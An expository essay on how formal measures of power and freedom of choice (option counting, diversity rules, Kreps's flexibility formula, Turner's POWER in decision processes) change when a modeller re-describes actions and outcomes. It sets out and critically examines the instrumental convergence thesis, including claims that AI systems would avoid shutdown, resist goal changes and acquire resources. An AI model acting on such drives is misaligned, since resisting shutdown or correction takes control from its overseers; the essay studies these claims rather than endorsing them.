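# How formal measures of power depend on the way actions and outcomes are counted

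## What the measures count and what re-description changes

A formal measure of power is a rule for calculating how much an agent could bring about from its position. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Some measures count the agent's options, while others average how well the agent could achieve each of a large number of possible goals. Both kinds need a list of the agent's possible actions and of the possible outcomes, and the modeller has some freedom in writing that list. One modeller might write "the lamp is on", while another divides this into "the lamp is on and the cat is asleep" and "the lamp is on and the cat is awake". If the measure gives different results for these two descriptions of the same room, part of the result reflects the modeller's habits rather than the agent's position.

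Much of the interest in such measures comes from research on AI safety. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) argue that people need a measure of power to recognise when an AI system is amassing it, and to track how much humans retain as control passes to such systems in many small steps. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) go further and propose human power as the quantity an AI system should try to increase. Their measure is close to a count of attainable goals. A person who can attain any one of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8, or three bits, of power.

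### The instrumental convergence thesis

Much of this work aims to test Omohundro's (2007) claim, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would try to improve themselves, keep others from altering their goals, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to a chess example. A program whose goal is to play good chess can't play once someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on. The same reasoning applies to almost any other simple goal. Omohundro admits that it fails for some "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but sets these aside as irrelevant to most real systems. He may well be right, but this is a judgement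 about how much weight such goals deserve, and the chess argument contains no method for assigning weights. The post ends by calling for a rigorous science of goal-driven systems.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual form and its name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. A final goal is one the agent has for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to it. Bostrom wanted to use the thesis to predict what intelligent agents will do. He also held that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so an observer cannot infer a machine's goals from its intelligence. But if the same means serve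 most goals, the observer can still predict some of the machine's behaviour. For instance, an agent that places no value on its own survival still has a reason to survive until next year if its goal concerns next year.

Two philosophers have pointed out that Bostrom's sentence makes two claims. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates what would be valuable for an agent to have from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction, calling the two claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals too, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank. A measure of power bears most directly on the value of having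 something, so forecasting behaviour also requires knowing what the agent would have to do or give up to get it, and what the alternatives are.

### Outcomes, and goals drawn at random

To test the thesis without knowing an agent's goals, a modeller describes the situation first and leaves the goal unspecified. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, does this with a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some forks, chance determines it with known probabilities at the others, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each of its own forks, so each strategy yields a lottery, which is a probability for every outcome. A utility function represents the goal by giving each outcome a number, and the agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility. For example, if soup has utility 1 and stew 0.4, a strategy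 with an even chance of either has an expected utility of 0.7. On Tarsney's account, a position gives the agent more power when it offers a wider range of lotteries.

Computer scientists more often use a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built the best-known theory of power-seeking on this model. Here the goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number, and the agent collects rewards as it moves. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that lie further off. The value of a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is

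R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = ½, a reward of 8 three steps away adds 1 to the total. With γ = 0 nothing beyond the present state counts in the sum, and in the limit as γ shrinks towards 0 the agent simply grabs the best next state. A policy names an action for every state, and an optimal policy is one that achieves the greatest expected total. (POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues propose, averages that greatest total over many reward functions, after some adjustments.)

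Tarsney assigns numbers to the ends of paths, while Turner and colleagues assign them to the states along the way. "Outcome" can refer to whatever a goal assigns numbers to, whether that is a final state, a sequence of observations, or a whole way the world might go.

The goal still has to be specified, but someone may know the environment a system will run in without knowing exactly what reward its developers will use, or may want to reason about systems that do not exist yet. The usual approach is to draw the goal at random. In the simplest version, each outcome's value is drawn independently from the same distribution, which gives independent and identically distributed (IID) goals. Another version starts from a single goal and shuffles which outcome gets which value. The set of all goals this shuffling can produce is called the goal's orbit.

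Suppose a left-hand door leads to outcome A, and a right-hand door leads to a room where the agent can pick B or C. The agent's goal gives one outcome a value of 3, another 2 and another 1. There are six ways to assign these values, and in four of them B or C has the value 3, so the right-hand door is the better choice. If all six are equally likely, going right has an optimality probability of 4/6, or about 67%. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, because someone who doesn't know the agent's goal can still predict that it will probably go right.

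Tarsney makes weaker assumptions than Gallow about how an agent's utilities are randomly distributed. Tarsney requires that any assignment of utilities be as likely as any of its shufflings, that no region of possible utility functions have zero probability, and that the agent almost surely not value all outcomes alike. Gallow, who calls his imagined agent Sia, requires that every world have the same expected value, that the spread around that value be symmetrical, and that the values be independent, so that learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes another. Both hold that modellers should not favour any outcome in advance, but what counts as an outcome depends on the modeller's list. A modeller who is impartial between A, B and C is already not impartial between left and right, and one with a different list would have been impartial between different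 things.

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Alexander Turner, the lead author of the MDP work, describes a worry that Turner once accepted and now thinks is wrong. The worry is that a single state in the diagram might really be a million states that look alike to us, and optimal policies would then tend to head for it. Turner now rejects this because the agent's implementation and the dynamics of the task determine the model. In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner reports hearing from several people that the results need subjective modelling decisions.

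### Five re-descriptions

A re-description changes the list of actions or outcomes but not the situation. Many change the grain, which is how finely the list separates one outcome from another.

The simplest form of re-description is duplicating an action. Suppose a pedestrian crossing has a button on each side of a pole, both connected to the same wire. A modeller can list one action, "press", or two, "press left" and "press right", and the traffic behaves the same either way.

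Merging outcomes means letting one entry stand for several, as when a school records "pass" in place of marks of 64 and 71. Merging also limits the goals a modeller can express, because a modeller whose list has only "pass" and "fail" cannot write down a preference for 71 over 64.

Splitting runs the other way, replacing one outcome with several. In a chosen split, the agent decides which of the new outcomes occurs, as when "dinner at home" becomes "pasta", "rice" and "soup" and the cook picks one. In a chance split, the agent has no say, as when "the parcel arrives" becomes "the parcel arrives in sunshine" and "the parcel arrives in rain". The cook can give soup a probability of 1, but the sender has to accept whatever probability the forecast gives to rain. Heitzig and Potham remark that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can only choose between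 two coin tosses. Relatedly, Tarsney thinks that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is arguably impossible if one individuates outcomes finely enough. For example, anyone can make soup, but nobody can make it with each noodle in a place specified beforehand.

Finally, a modeller can add an action log, a part of the outcome that records every action taken, whether or not it had any effect. In chess, for example, two games can reach the same position through different orders of moves, so they end with the same board but different score sheets. Such records allow goals to depend on the path taken. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example "Eat an apple after finishing the coffee". The state of the kitchen at a single moment does not show whether this happened, but once a state includes its own history, the goal picks out a set of states like any other.

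The action log has a counterpart in philosophy. Gallow calls a decision "small world" if two different acts could bring about the same world, and "grand world" if the worlds always differ according to what Sia did. He then gives Sia a sure way to bring about each world, plus one act with an uncertain result. In the small-world version, no set of desires makes the uncertain act better than all the sure ones. In the grand-world version, infinitely many do, since Sia might, for example, like not knowing what is coming. Gallow argues that real agents face grand-world decisions, because even a machine that wants to calculate digits of π may mind the time that any other project takes away from calculating.

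None of these operations should alter what the agent can physically do or how likely each physical consequence is. An operation that alters either is a real change rather than a re-description. For example, merging two fire exits into one entry and welding one of them shut both shorten the list of exits by one, but only the welding is a real change.

A case from Thorstad shows how easily a change in the machine can be confused with a change in its description. He takes a model in which shutdown is a single state and replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state corresponds to something harmless, such as counting sheep. If engineers build Dreamland, the change is real, because the machine can do things it could not do before. If the machine could already do all of this and an earlier modeller had counted it as "shutdown",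 then the modeller who draws the network is choosing to split one state into many. If nothing inside the machine corresponds to the moves, the new model is false. Thorstad uses the case to pose a dilemma. Either most goals now favour entering Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would value its near-identical states alike, in which case the number of states was never good evidence about behaviour. He has considerable sympathy for the idea that the agent would value them alike.

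### The stop/go machine

The measures can be compared on equal terms using a small machine with a screen and a few buttons. The machine first chooses "stop" or "go", and either way it then presses 0 or 1 three times. The screen shows each press after "go" but stays blank after "stop", even though the buttons still go down. Nothing is random, and nobody knows the machine's goal.

The modeller still has to choose what counts as an outcome. It could be what the screen shows at the end, or everything the screen has shown, in order. It could also include a log of the presses, which would make 0‑1‑1 and 1‑0‑0 different outcomes even if the screen stays blank. The modeller could also apply the other operations, by listing a second 0 button on the same wire as the first, or by splitting the blank screen into two outcomes by chance, according to whether a speck of dust has settled on its left or right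 half.

Each measure needs to be checked under each re-description for three possible changes. The re-description may change the measure's number, its ranking of the position after "go" against the position after "stop", or the prediction of which of the two a machine with a randomly drawn goal is more likely to pick.

A change in the number alone may be harmless, as when a thermometer switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it matters when someone uses the number directly. Heitzig and Potham, for example, trade one person's power off against another's, which takes more than the order of positions. A change in the ranking is more serious for anyone who wants to know whether a system has gained or lost power. Rankings can also differ between measures when the description is fixed. In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared three quantities, including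 empowerment (the greatest amount of information an agent's actions can carry into its later observations) and a version of Heitzig and Potham's measure, and all three agreed on the best state about half the time. For the instrumental convergence thesis, the predicted choice matters most, because the thesis is about what agents will do. That choice need not follow the ranking, since an agent may have to give something up to reach the more powerful position. In the stop/go machine, the agent gives up the same amount whichever button it presses, so this cannot explain a change in the predicted choice when the description changes.

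## Counting options, and the problem of near-identical ones

The simplest measure of an agent's power is the number of options open to it. For the stop/go machine, that number depends on what the modeller lists as options. If the options are sequences of button presses, the machine has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 after "go" and 8 after "stop". If they are the sequences the screen can show, it has 8 after "go" and one after "stop". Listing a second 0 button on the same wire raises the number of press sequences to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A modeller who listed that button only after "stop" would count more options with a blank screen (27) than with a working one (8).

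Economists and philosophers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom. People often claim that the citizens of one country are freer than those of another, and testing such a claim requires a way to compare what different people can do. Welfare economists usually compare opportunity sets, which are lists of options from which a person can pick only one, like the dishes on a menu.

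### Three axioms that leave only counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked which rankings satisfy three conditions that look harmless. Write A ≽ B for "A offers at least as much freedom as B", A ≻ B for "A offers more", and A ~ B for a tie. The conditions are:

- Indifference: {x} ~ {y} for any two options. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever that option is.
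- Monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are distinct. Two options are better than one.
- Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets never changes their order.

Suppose also that the ranking is transitive, so that if A ≽ B and B ≽ D, then A ≽ D. Suppose we replace one option in a set, x, with an option from outside it, y, and let C be the options that stay. Indifference gives {x} ~ {y}. If we add the members of C to both sides one at a time, independence preserves the tie each time, so C ∪ {x} ~ C ∪ {y}. A swap therefore never changes a set's rank. Since a series of swaps can turn any set into any other of the same size, transitivity implies that all sets of the same size tie.

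For sets of different sizes, start from {x, y} ≻ {x} and add the members of C in the same way. The result is C ∪ {x, y} ≻ C ∪ {x}, so one more option is always an improvement. Only one ranking is left:

A ≽ B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|,

where |A| is the number of options in A.

Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend this ranking, which they called "the naive principle of simply counting". According to *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees 2004), they regarded their theorem as a sort of impossibility result. If three plausible conditions lead to an unacceptable rule, at least one of them must be rejected.

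Pattanaik and Xu give an example with three ways to travel: a train, a red car and a blue car. Indifference implies {train} ~ {blue car}. Adding the red car to both sides gives {train, red car} ~ {blue car, red car}, by independence. But a traveller who can choose between a train and a car surely has more choice than one who can only choose the colour of the car. The derivation uses only these two axioms. Indifference compares people who have no choice at all, so similarity between options doesn't matter there. The problem is independence, which treats the red car as an equal addition to both sets, although it gives one traveller something new and the other almost nothing new. Pattanaik and Xu drew the same conclusion and suggested dropping independence.

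Monotonicity also goes wrong with exact copies. If a modeller lists one car twice, under two names, then {car, same car} ≻ {car}, and the driver is ranked as having more freedom only because of the duplicate entry. Monotonicity properly covers only distinct options, but the axioms contain no test of distinctness, so the modeller has to decide which options are distinct before counting them.

### Counting kinds, and measuring distances

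In 2000 the same two economists published a rule that counts kinds of option instead. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, explain how it works. The modeller first declares every pair of options either similar or dissimilar, then sorts a set into groups whose members are all similar to one another, using as few groups as possible. If φ(A) is that smallest number of groups, then

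A ≽ B exactly when φ(A) ≥ φ(B).

The two cars fit in one group, but the train and the red car need two. Adding an exact duplicate never raises φ, because the duplicate can always go in the same group as the original.

This rule keeps part of independence. If A ranks at least as high as B, adding the same option to both preserves that order, provided the option increases the number of groups in A. For example, the red car adds a group to {train}, so {train, red car} must rank at least as high as {blue car, red car}. The red car adds no group to {blue car}, so the rule does not require the opposite ranking and no longer forces the unwanted tie.

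Similarity doesn't always sort options into neat groups, however. Suppose a driver can leave at any moment between 9:00 and 10:00, and two departure times count as similar if they are at most ten minutes apart. Then 9:00 is similar to 9:10, and 9:10 to 9:20, but 9:00 is not similar to 9:20. The three times need two groups, the same number that 9:00 and 9:20 need on their own. If the modeller lists a departure every ten minutes, there are seven options and φ is 4. If the modeller lists one every minute, there are 61 options and φ is 6. Listing even more departures leaves φ at 6. The rule therefore limits how much a modeller can raise φ by splitting options, but the modeller sets that limit by choosing the threshold. With a five-minute threshold, the limit would be 12.

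Van Hees objects that a yes-or-no judgement of similarity ignores degrees of similarity. A blue train has more in common with a red bus than with a glass of wine, but if the modeller calls both pairs dissimilar, each pair contains two groups and they count as equally diverse. Van Hees shows that the obvious remedy, measuring how much the options differ, is surprisingly hard.

Van Hees replaces independence with a condition that takes distance into account. The distance between a set and a new option is the distance from that option to the nearest member of the set. If a traveller can go to Greece for one, two, three or four weeks, for example, the distance between the set of one- and two-week trips and the four-week trip is measured from the two-week trip. When two sets tie and the same new option is added to both, the set further from that option then ranks higher. When one set already ranks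 higher and is at least as far from the new option as the other, it still ranks higher after the addition.

Adding the three-week holiday to both sides of the tie {1} ~ {4} gives {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}, because it is two weeks from 1 but only one week from 4. Adding the two-week holiday next keeps the same order, {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}, because it is one week from the nearest member of either set. If the two-week holiday is added first, the result is {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}, and adding the three-week holiday then gives {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}. The two final rankings contradict each other, so no ranking can satisfy both indifference and this condition. Measuring the distance to the furthest member leads to a similar contradiction.

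Rosenbaum proposes using only the greatest distance between any two options in the set. Adding copies of an option cannot increase this distance, but van Hees points out that, by this measure, a person who may voice only the two most extreme political opinions has as much freedom of speech as someone who may also voice everything in between.

Bossert and colleagues describe a measure that avoids the contradiction by adding distances in a fixed order. The modeller finds the option most crowded by its neighbours, records its distance from the nearest one, removes it, and repeats until one option is left. The diversity of the set is the sum of the recorded distances. For holidays of one, two and three weeks, the modeller removes the two-week holiday first and records a distance of 1. The remaining two are 2 apart, so the total is 3. Holidays of two, three and four weeks also total 3. Under this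 measure, a near-copy adds only about as much as its distance from the original.

### Adding up attributes

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, proposed adding up the features of the options rather than the distances between them. Each attribute f has a weight λ_f of zero or more, and the diversity of a set S is

v(S) = the sum of λ_f over every attribute f that at least one option in S has.

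Each attribute counts once, however many options share it. Nehring and Puppe illustrate this with animals in a later handbook chapter, *Diversity*. A whale and a rhinoceros are both mammals, so the diversity of the pair is the sum of their separate values minus the weight of "mammal". If "mammal" is the only shared attribute that matters, the diversity of a whale and a shark is the full sum of their separate values, because a shark is not a mammal.

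In the case of travel, if "train" and "car" each have a weight of 1, and "red" and "blue" each have a weight of 0.1, then {train, blue car} scores 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1 and {red car, blue car} scores 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.

| Options | Plain count | Groups of similar options | Weighted attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue car | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| red car, blue car | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| train, blue car | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
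| train, red car, blue car | 3 | 2 | 2.2 |

Independence clearly fails here, because adding the red car to both sets reverses their ranking. The train alone scores 1 and the blue car alone scores 1.1, but with the red car added, the set with the train scores 2.1 and the set with the blue car scores 1.2. Indifference also fails slightly, because single options no longer all score the same. Giving the train a colour of its own, worth 0.1, would restore indifference.

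An exact copy has no new attributes and adds nothing, but the small weights of near-copies can add up. A garage with twelve cars in twelve colours scores 1 + 12 × 0.1 = 2.2, which is more than a train and a blue car. A modeller who finds that absurd could cap the combined weight of all the colours, but would then have to decide which attributes belong under the same cap. Nehring and Puppe note that there are as many potential attributes as there are non-empty subsets of the options, which is 7 for three options and 1,023 for ten. The modeller's freedom has moved from the list of options to the list of attributes, where it is at least easier to see and argue about. Ammann and Puppe (2024), in *Preference diversity*, apply the method to groups of decision makers, with each person's preferences in the place of an animal species.

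Nehring and Puppe contrast their approach with measures that treat diversity as evenness. One common index, used in ecology, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each type. For a list of one train and one car, it gives 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2, or two effective types. For one train and nine cars, it gives 1 / (0.1² + 0.9²), or about 1.2. The index may suit a forest in which one species has crowded out the rest, but it is an odd measure of options, because listing the same car nine times instead of once would make the traveller seem less free.

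### Whether actions have a number

All of these measures start from a finite list. Some philosophers doubt that there is a definite list to start from, because any action seems to divide into further actions without end. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, traces the debate back to a formula by Hillel Steiner. If F is the number of actions a person is free to perform and U the number that others prevent, the person's degree of freedom is

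F / (F + U).

Suppose there are eight actions and two are blocked. The degree of freedom is 6/8, or 0.75. If the modeller lists one of the open actions twice, it rises to 7/9, about 0.78. Listing a blocked action twice instead lowers it to 6/9, about 0.67. Splitting every action into ten gives 60/80, which is still 0.75. Steiner's ratio therefore stays the same only if open and blocked actions are divided in the same proportion, and a finer description may not do that.

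If the counts are infinite, the ratio cannot be calculated. The philosopher Ian Carter, who broadly accepts Steiner's formula, traced one form of this problem to Alvin Goldman's theory of action, which treats every property of an action as a separate act. On this theory, a driver who puts an arm out of the window performs separate acts of extending an arm, signalling a turn and perhaps alarming a cyclist, and the list could go on forever. Carter instead adopts Donald Davidson's view that these are several descriptions of one act, the movement of the arm.

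If one person's clap can start an avalanche and another's can't, the first person seems to have more freedom, though both make the same movement. Carter therefore weights each act by the space and time that it and its foreseeable effects take up. Where the effects of two acts overlap, as when a person could fire the same shot with either hand, Carter counts the overlap only once. Space and time may be infinitely divisible, so Carter also picks a smallest unit of each and treats the world as a grid. An act is then a path through the cells of the grid, and each person has finitely many possible acts.

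The choice of grid matters more when one counts whole movements than when one counts positions. Suppose a lever can jump to any of ten notches at each tick of a clock, and five notches are blocked. Half of the positions are open, as they would be with fifty of a hundred notches blocked. But if each option is a whole sequence of positions, the open share is a quarter over two ticks and less than a thousandth over ten. A modeller who divided the same period into more ticks would therefore find the same person much less free. Carter's rule against counting overlaps twice should remove most of this effect, but it also raises Cote's question of why one should count acts at all. One could instead measure the whole region of space and time that a person and the effects of their acts could ever occupy, which requires no smallest unit.

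Carter thinks that his method also handles variety, because similar acts tend to have overlapping effects. This works for two cars on the same road, but less well for two speeches from the same platform, one praising the government and one attacking it, because the speeches could take up almost exactly the same space and time. Cote doubts that physical extent explains why varied options matter, and adds that the method is hopeless for particular freedoms such as free speech, because it would involve estimating the movements and effects of every speech a person could ever give.

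Cote prefers the economists' approach, in which the theorist chooses how finely to describe the options, for example by sorting speech into academic, religious and anti-government speech. Cote admits that this choice reflects the theorist's values but doesn't think this counts against the approach, since the theorist can still use Carter's units instead. This seems fair if the aim is to compare two people for a stated purpose, but the approach doesn't produce a number that is the same on every reasonable list of options.

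Matthew Kramer disagrees with Carter about which actions belong in the formula. For Kramer, a person is free to do what they are able to do, unfree to do what someone else prevents, and neither free nor unfree to do what they are unable to do for other reasons. Kramer claims that theories with only two categories imply infinite degrees of freedom or unfreedom, but Carter (2022) rejects this charge in *Freedom Without Trimmings*. Even when the numbers are finite, the choice can make a large difference to Steiner's ratio. The person with six open actions and two blocked ones might also be too weak to perform ten others that nobody prevents. Counting those ten as free gives a ratio of 16/18, about 0.89. Counting them as unfree gives 6/18, about 0.33, and leaving them out keeps the ratio at 0.75.

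### What the options are worth

People who agree on a list of options might still disagree about whether its length measures freedom. Amartya Sen argued that it doesn't, using an example about going home from the office. In one case a person can only hop home on one leg, and in the other they can only walk normally. By indifference, the two cases offer equal freedom because each has only one option. Sen found this absurd, since nearly anyone would rather walk. He concluded that judging how much effective freedom a person has requires considering what that person prefers.

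Van Hees replies that preferences bear on how valuable a person's freedom is, not on how much of it there is. Cote agrees and considers indifference beyond serious doubt, because two people without any choice are equally unfree. The two sides may partly be talking about different things. The instrumental convergence thesis requires knowing how well a position would serve an agent. That calls for something closer to Sen's notion of freedom, because a long list of useless options won't help the agent achieve anything.

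Jones and Sugden suggested in 1982 that the preferences that count are those a reasonable person in the agent's position might have. They proved that this idea is hard to combine with indifference. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to {hop} gives them an option they strictly prefer, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. Adding hopping to {walk} gives none of them such an option, so {walk, hop} ~ {walk}. It follows that {walk} ≻ {hop}, but indifference requires the two to tie.

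A compromise that counts only the options some reasonable person would rank as best excludes hopping but still counts duplicates. If a car is best under some reasonable preference, an exact copy of it is also best, so the rule counts both. To avoid this, a measure has to use how good the best option is, rather than how many options share first place.

### Flexibility and uncertain tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, did this for a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. Such a person prefers flexibility if no menu is ever worse than a smaller menu contained in it. They may also strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone, which would make no sense if they already knew what they were going to pick. Kreps proved that, under one further condition, the person ranks menus as if they were uncertain about their own future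 tastes. The condition is that if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding the same items to a larger menu brings none either. The value of a menu A is then

V(A) = Σₛ maxₓ∈A uₛ(x),

where s runs over the possible tastes and uₛ(x) is the value of option x under taste s, with the importance of the taste already included. In words, find the best available option for each taste and add up the results.

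Suppose the traveller might want either to read or to be alone tomorrow. If they want to read, the train is worth 1 and each car 0.2. If they want to be alone, each car is worth 1 and the train 0.3. Having both the train and the blue car is worth 1 + 1 = 2, more than having only the train (1.3) or only the blue car (1.2). Having both cars is worth 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, the same as having only the blue car, so the red car adds nothing.

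This holds for any number of copies. If a copy has the same value as the original under every taste, adding it to a menu that contains the original never raises the best available value, so the sum stays the same. If the copy is worth more under some taste, it can add at most that difference. For example, a traveller who might turn out to like red cars slightly more than blue ones has a slight reason to keep both options.

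Kreps's formula does not by itself rule out double counting. If there is one taste for each entry on the list, and it gives that entry a value of 1 and everything else 0, Kreps's sum equals the number of entries. Plain counting is therefore a special case of the formula, one which assumes that for every item, someone might want that item and have no use for anything else, including an exact copy of it. Nehring and Puppe's measure is also a special case, with one taste for each attribute. Kreps's theorem infers tastes from a person's ranking of menus, and often more than one set of tastes fits the same ranking. Without a ranking, the theorem gives a modeller no basis for choosing tastes. Turner and colleagues' POWER, a relative of Kreps's formula, uses randomly drawn goals instead, but if the values are IID across outcomes, two copies of an outcome will almost always get different values.

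## Average attainable value and what copying an outcome does to it

POWER applies the idea behind Kreps's formula to an MDP instead of a menu. Turner and colleagues based it on a view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution that the modeller chooses. V*(s) is the greatest discounted total reward achievable from s under any policy, and R(s) is the part of that total from s itself. E is the average over reward functions, weighted by their probabilities.

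Subtracting R(s) removes a reward that the agent gets whatever it does next. The rest is γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ puts this sum on the scale of a single reward. For example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every future step collects γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which the factor turns back into 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future rewards. The unscaled sum would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1, but POWER approaches a finite value that depends only on long-run rewards.

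Suppose rewards are IID and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in a state it can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can stay or move permanently to one other state, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Turner and colleagues also work out a case in between, where the agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state but must return on the next step. POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 when γ = ½, because an agent that prefers the neighbouring state can only be there every other step.

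The POWER of a state cannot exceed the expected value of the highest reward in the whole model. With ten states and uniform rewards, this limit is 10/11, and adding states to the model raises it. Turner and colleagues also proved that if the agent can move between two states in one step, in both directions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. A patient agent's POWER therefore changes noticeably only through gains or losses that it can't quickly reverse.

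### Comparing positions across many goals

POWER depends heavily on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution rewards being shut down and nothing else, the shutdown state has the most POWER. To get more general results, Turner and colleagues compare what the agent can do from each state and then ask how many goals favour each state.

Turner and colleagues describe an option by its visit distribution, which is the discounted time a policy spends in each state. Suppose γ = ½ and a robot starts in the hall, moves to the kitchen and stays there. It spends 1 unit of time in the hall and ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 unit in the kitchen. If the hall is worth 0.2 and the kitchen 0.6, the policy is worth 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The robot's options are all the visit distributions it can produce. Turner and colleagues set aside the dominated ones, which are never strictly better than all the others.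 For example, if the robot can settle in either the kitchen or the library, alternating between them is never better than settling in whichever is worth more.

An action's optimality probability is the probability that at least one optimal policy takes it when the reward function is drawn from the chosen distribution. If two actions tie for best, both count as optimal, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1.

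Turner and colleagues then compare two states, s and t. They say s has at least as much POWER as t "for most" goals if, in every orbit, at least as many goals favour s as favour t. Goals that favour neither state don't count. The definition also covers orbits made by shuffling a whole distribution of goals.

Their theorem is that s has at least as much POWER as t for most goals if the options at s include a relabelled copy of every undominated option at t. To make such a copy, the modeller swaps states in pairs, such as the garden with the kitchen, so that each pattern of visits available from t becomes one available from s. The proof makes the same swap in the goals. If t is better than s for a goal, then after the swap the agent can do at least as well from s as it previously could from t, and no better from t than it previously could from s, so the swapped goal favours s. Different goals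 remain different after the swap, so at least as many goals favour s as favour t.

In the earlier example with two doors, A is behind the left door, and B and C are behind the right. Two of the six assignments of values favour left because they give A the highest value. Swapping A's value with B's turns these into two assignments that favour right, and swapping A's with C's gives two more. The second swap is possible because the right side contains two copies of the left side.

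In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) turned this into a numerical bound. Under suitable conditions, if one side contains n copies of the other, it is at least as good for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. They apply the bound to a small MDP from the earlier work in which the agent can shut down at once or go left or right. The agent can stay forever in any of three states besides shutdown, and each counts as a copy of shutdown. Avoiding shutdown therefore maximises average reward for at least three quarters of every orbit, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

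These results compare only two positions at a time. If 60% of the goals in an orbit rank the kitchen above the hall and 60% rank the hall above the cellar, as few as 20% may do both. The count also weights every goal in an orbit equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some goals than others. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that a theorem that assumes so little about designers shows at most that they should use some judgement in choosing a goal. He adds that the theorems most directly support claims about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which fall short of the claim that AI systems would take control from people.

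### Splitting a final state

The effect of re-description is easiest to see in a model where every path ends in a final state and the agent hardly discounts the future. Almost all of the agent's total value then comes from the final state it reaches.

Suppose rewards are IID and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent can reach n final states. It picks the one with the highest reward. All n rewards are below x with probability xⁿ, so the average of the highest is

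∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

This is the agent's POWER. Suppose there are N final states, and the agent can reach m of them through a certain door. Each of the N is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going through that door is optimal with probability m/N.

The stop/go machine has eight final screens after "go" and a single blank one after "stop". Its POWER is 8/9 after "go" and 1/2 after "stop", and "go" is optimal with probability 8/9. (The POWER after "go" equals its optimality probability only because "stop" leads to exactly one outcome.)

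The formula m/N depends only on which reward is highest, so it holds for IID rewards from any distribution without ties. The formula n/(n + 1) requires uniform rewards. If each reward is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, POWER still increases with the number of final states n, but it equals 1 − (½)ⁿ, which is 3/4 for two states and 0.999 for ten.

Now suppose the left-hand door leads to a garden and the right-hand door leads to a choice of kitchen or library. The garden has k benches, and the agent can sit on any of them. One modeller lists the garden as a single outcome. Another lists each bench separately, which is a chosen split because the agent picks the bench. The second modeller therefore has k outcomes on the left and two on the right, so going left is optimal with probability k/(k + 2).

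| Outcomes listed for the garden (k) | POWER after going left | POWER after going right | Probability that left is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| 8 | 8/9 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 98 | 98/99 | 2/3 | 49/50 |

At k = 3, both the ranking by POWER and the predicted choice flip, although the garden and rooms are unchanged. They flip because the second modeller allows for goals that value one bench more than another, and under IID rewards nearly every goal does. A preference for one particular bench then counts for as much as a preference for the library over the kitchen.

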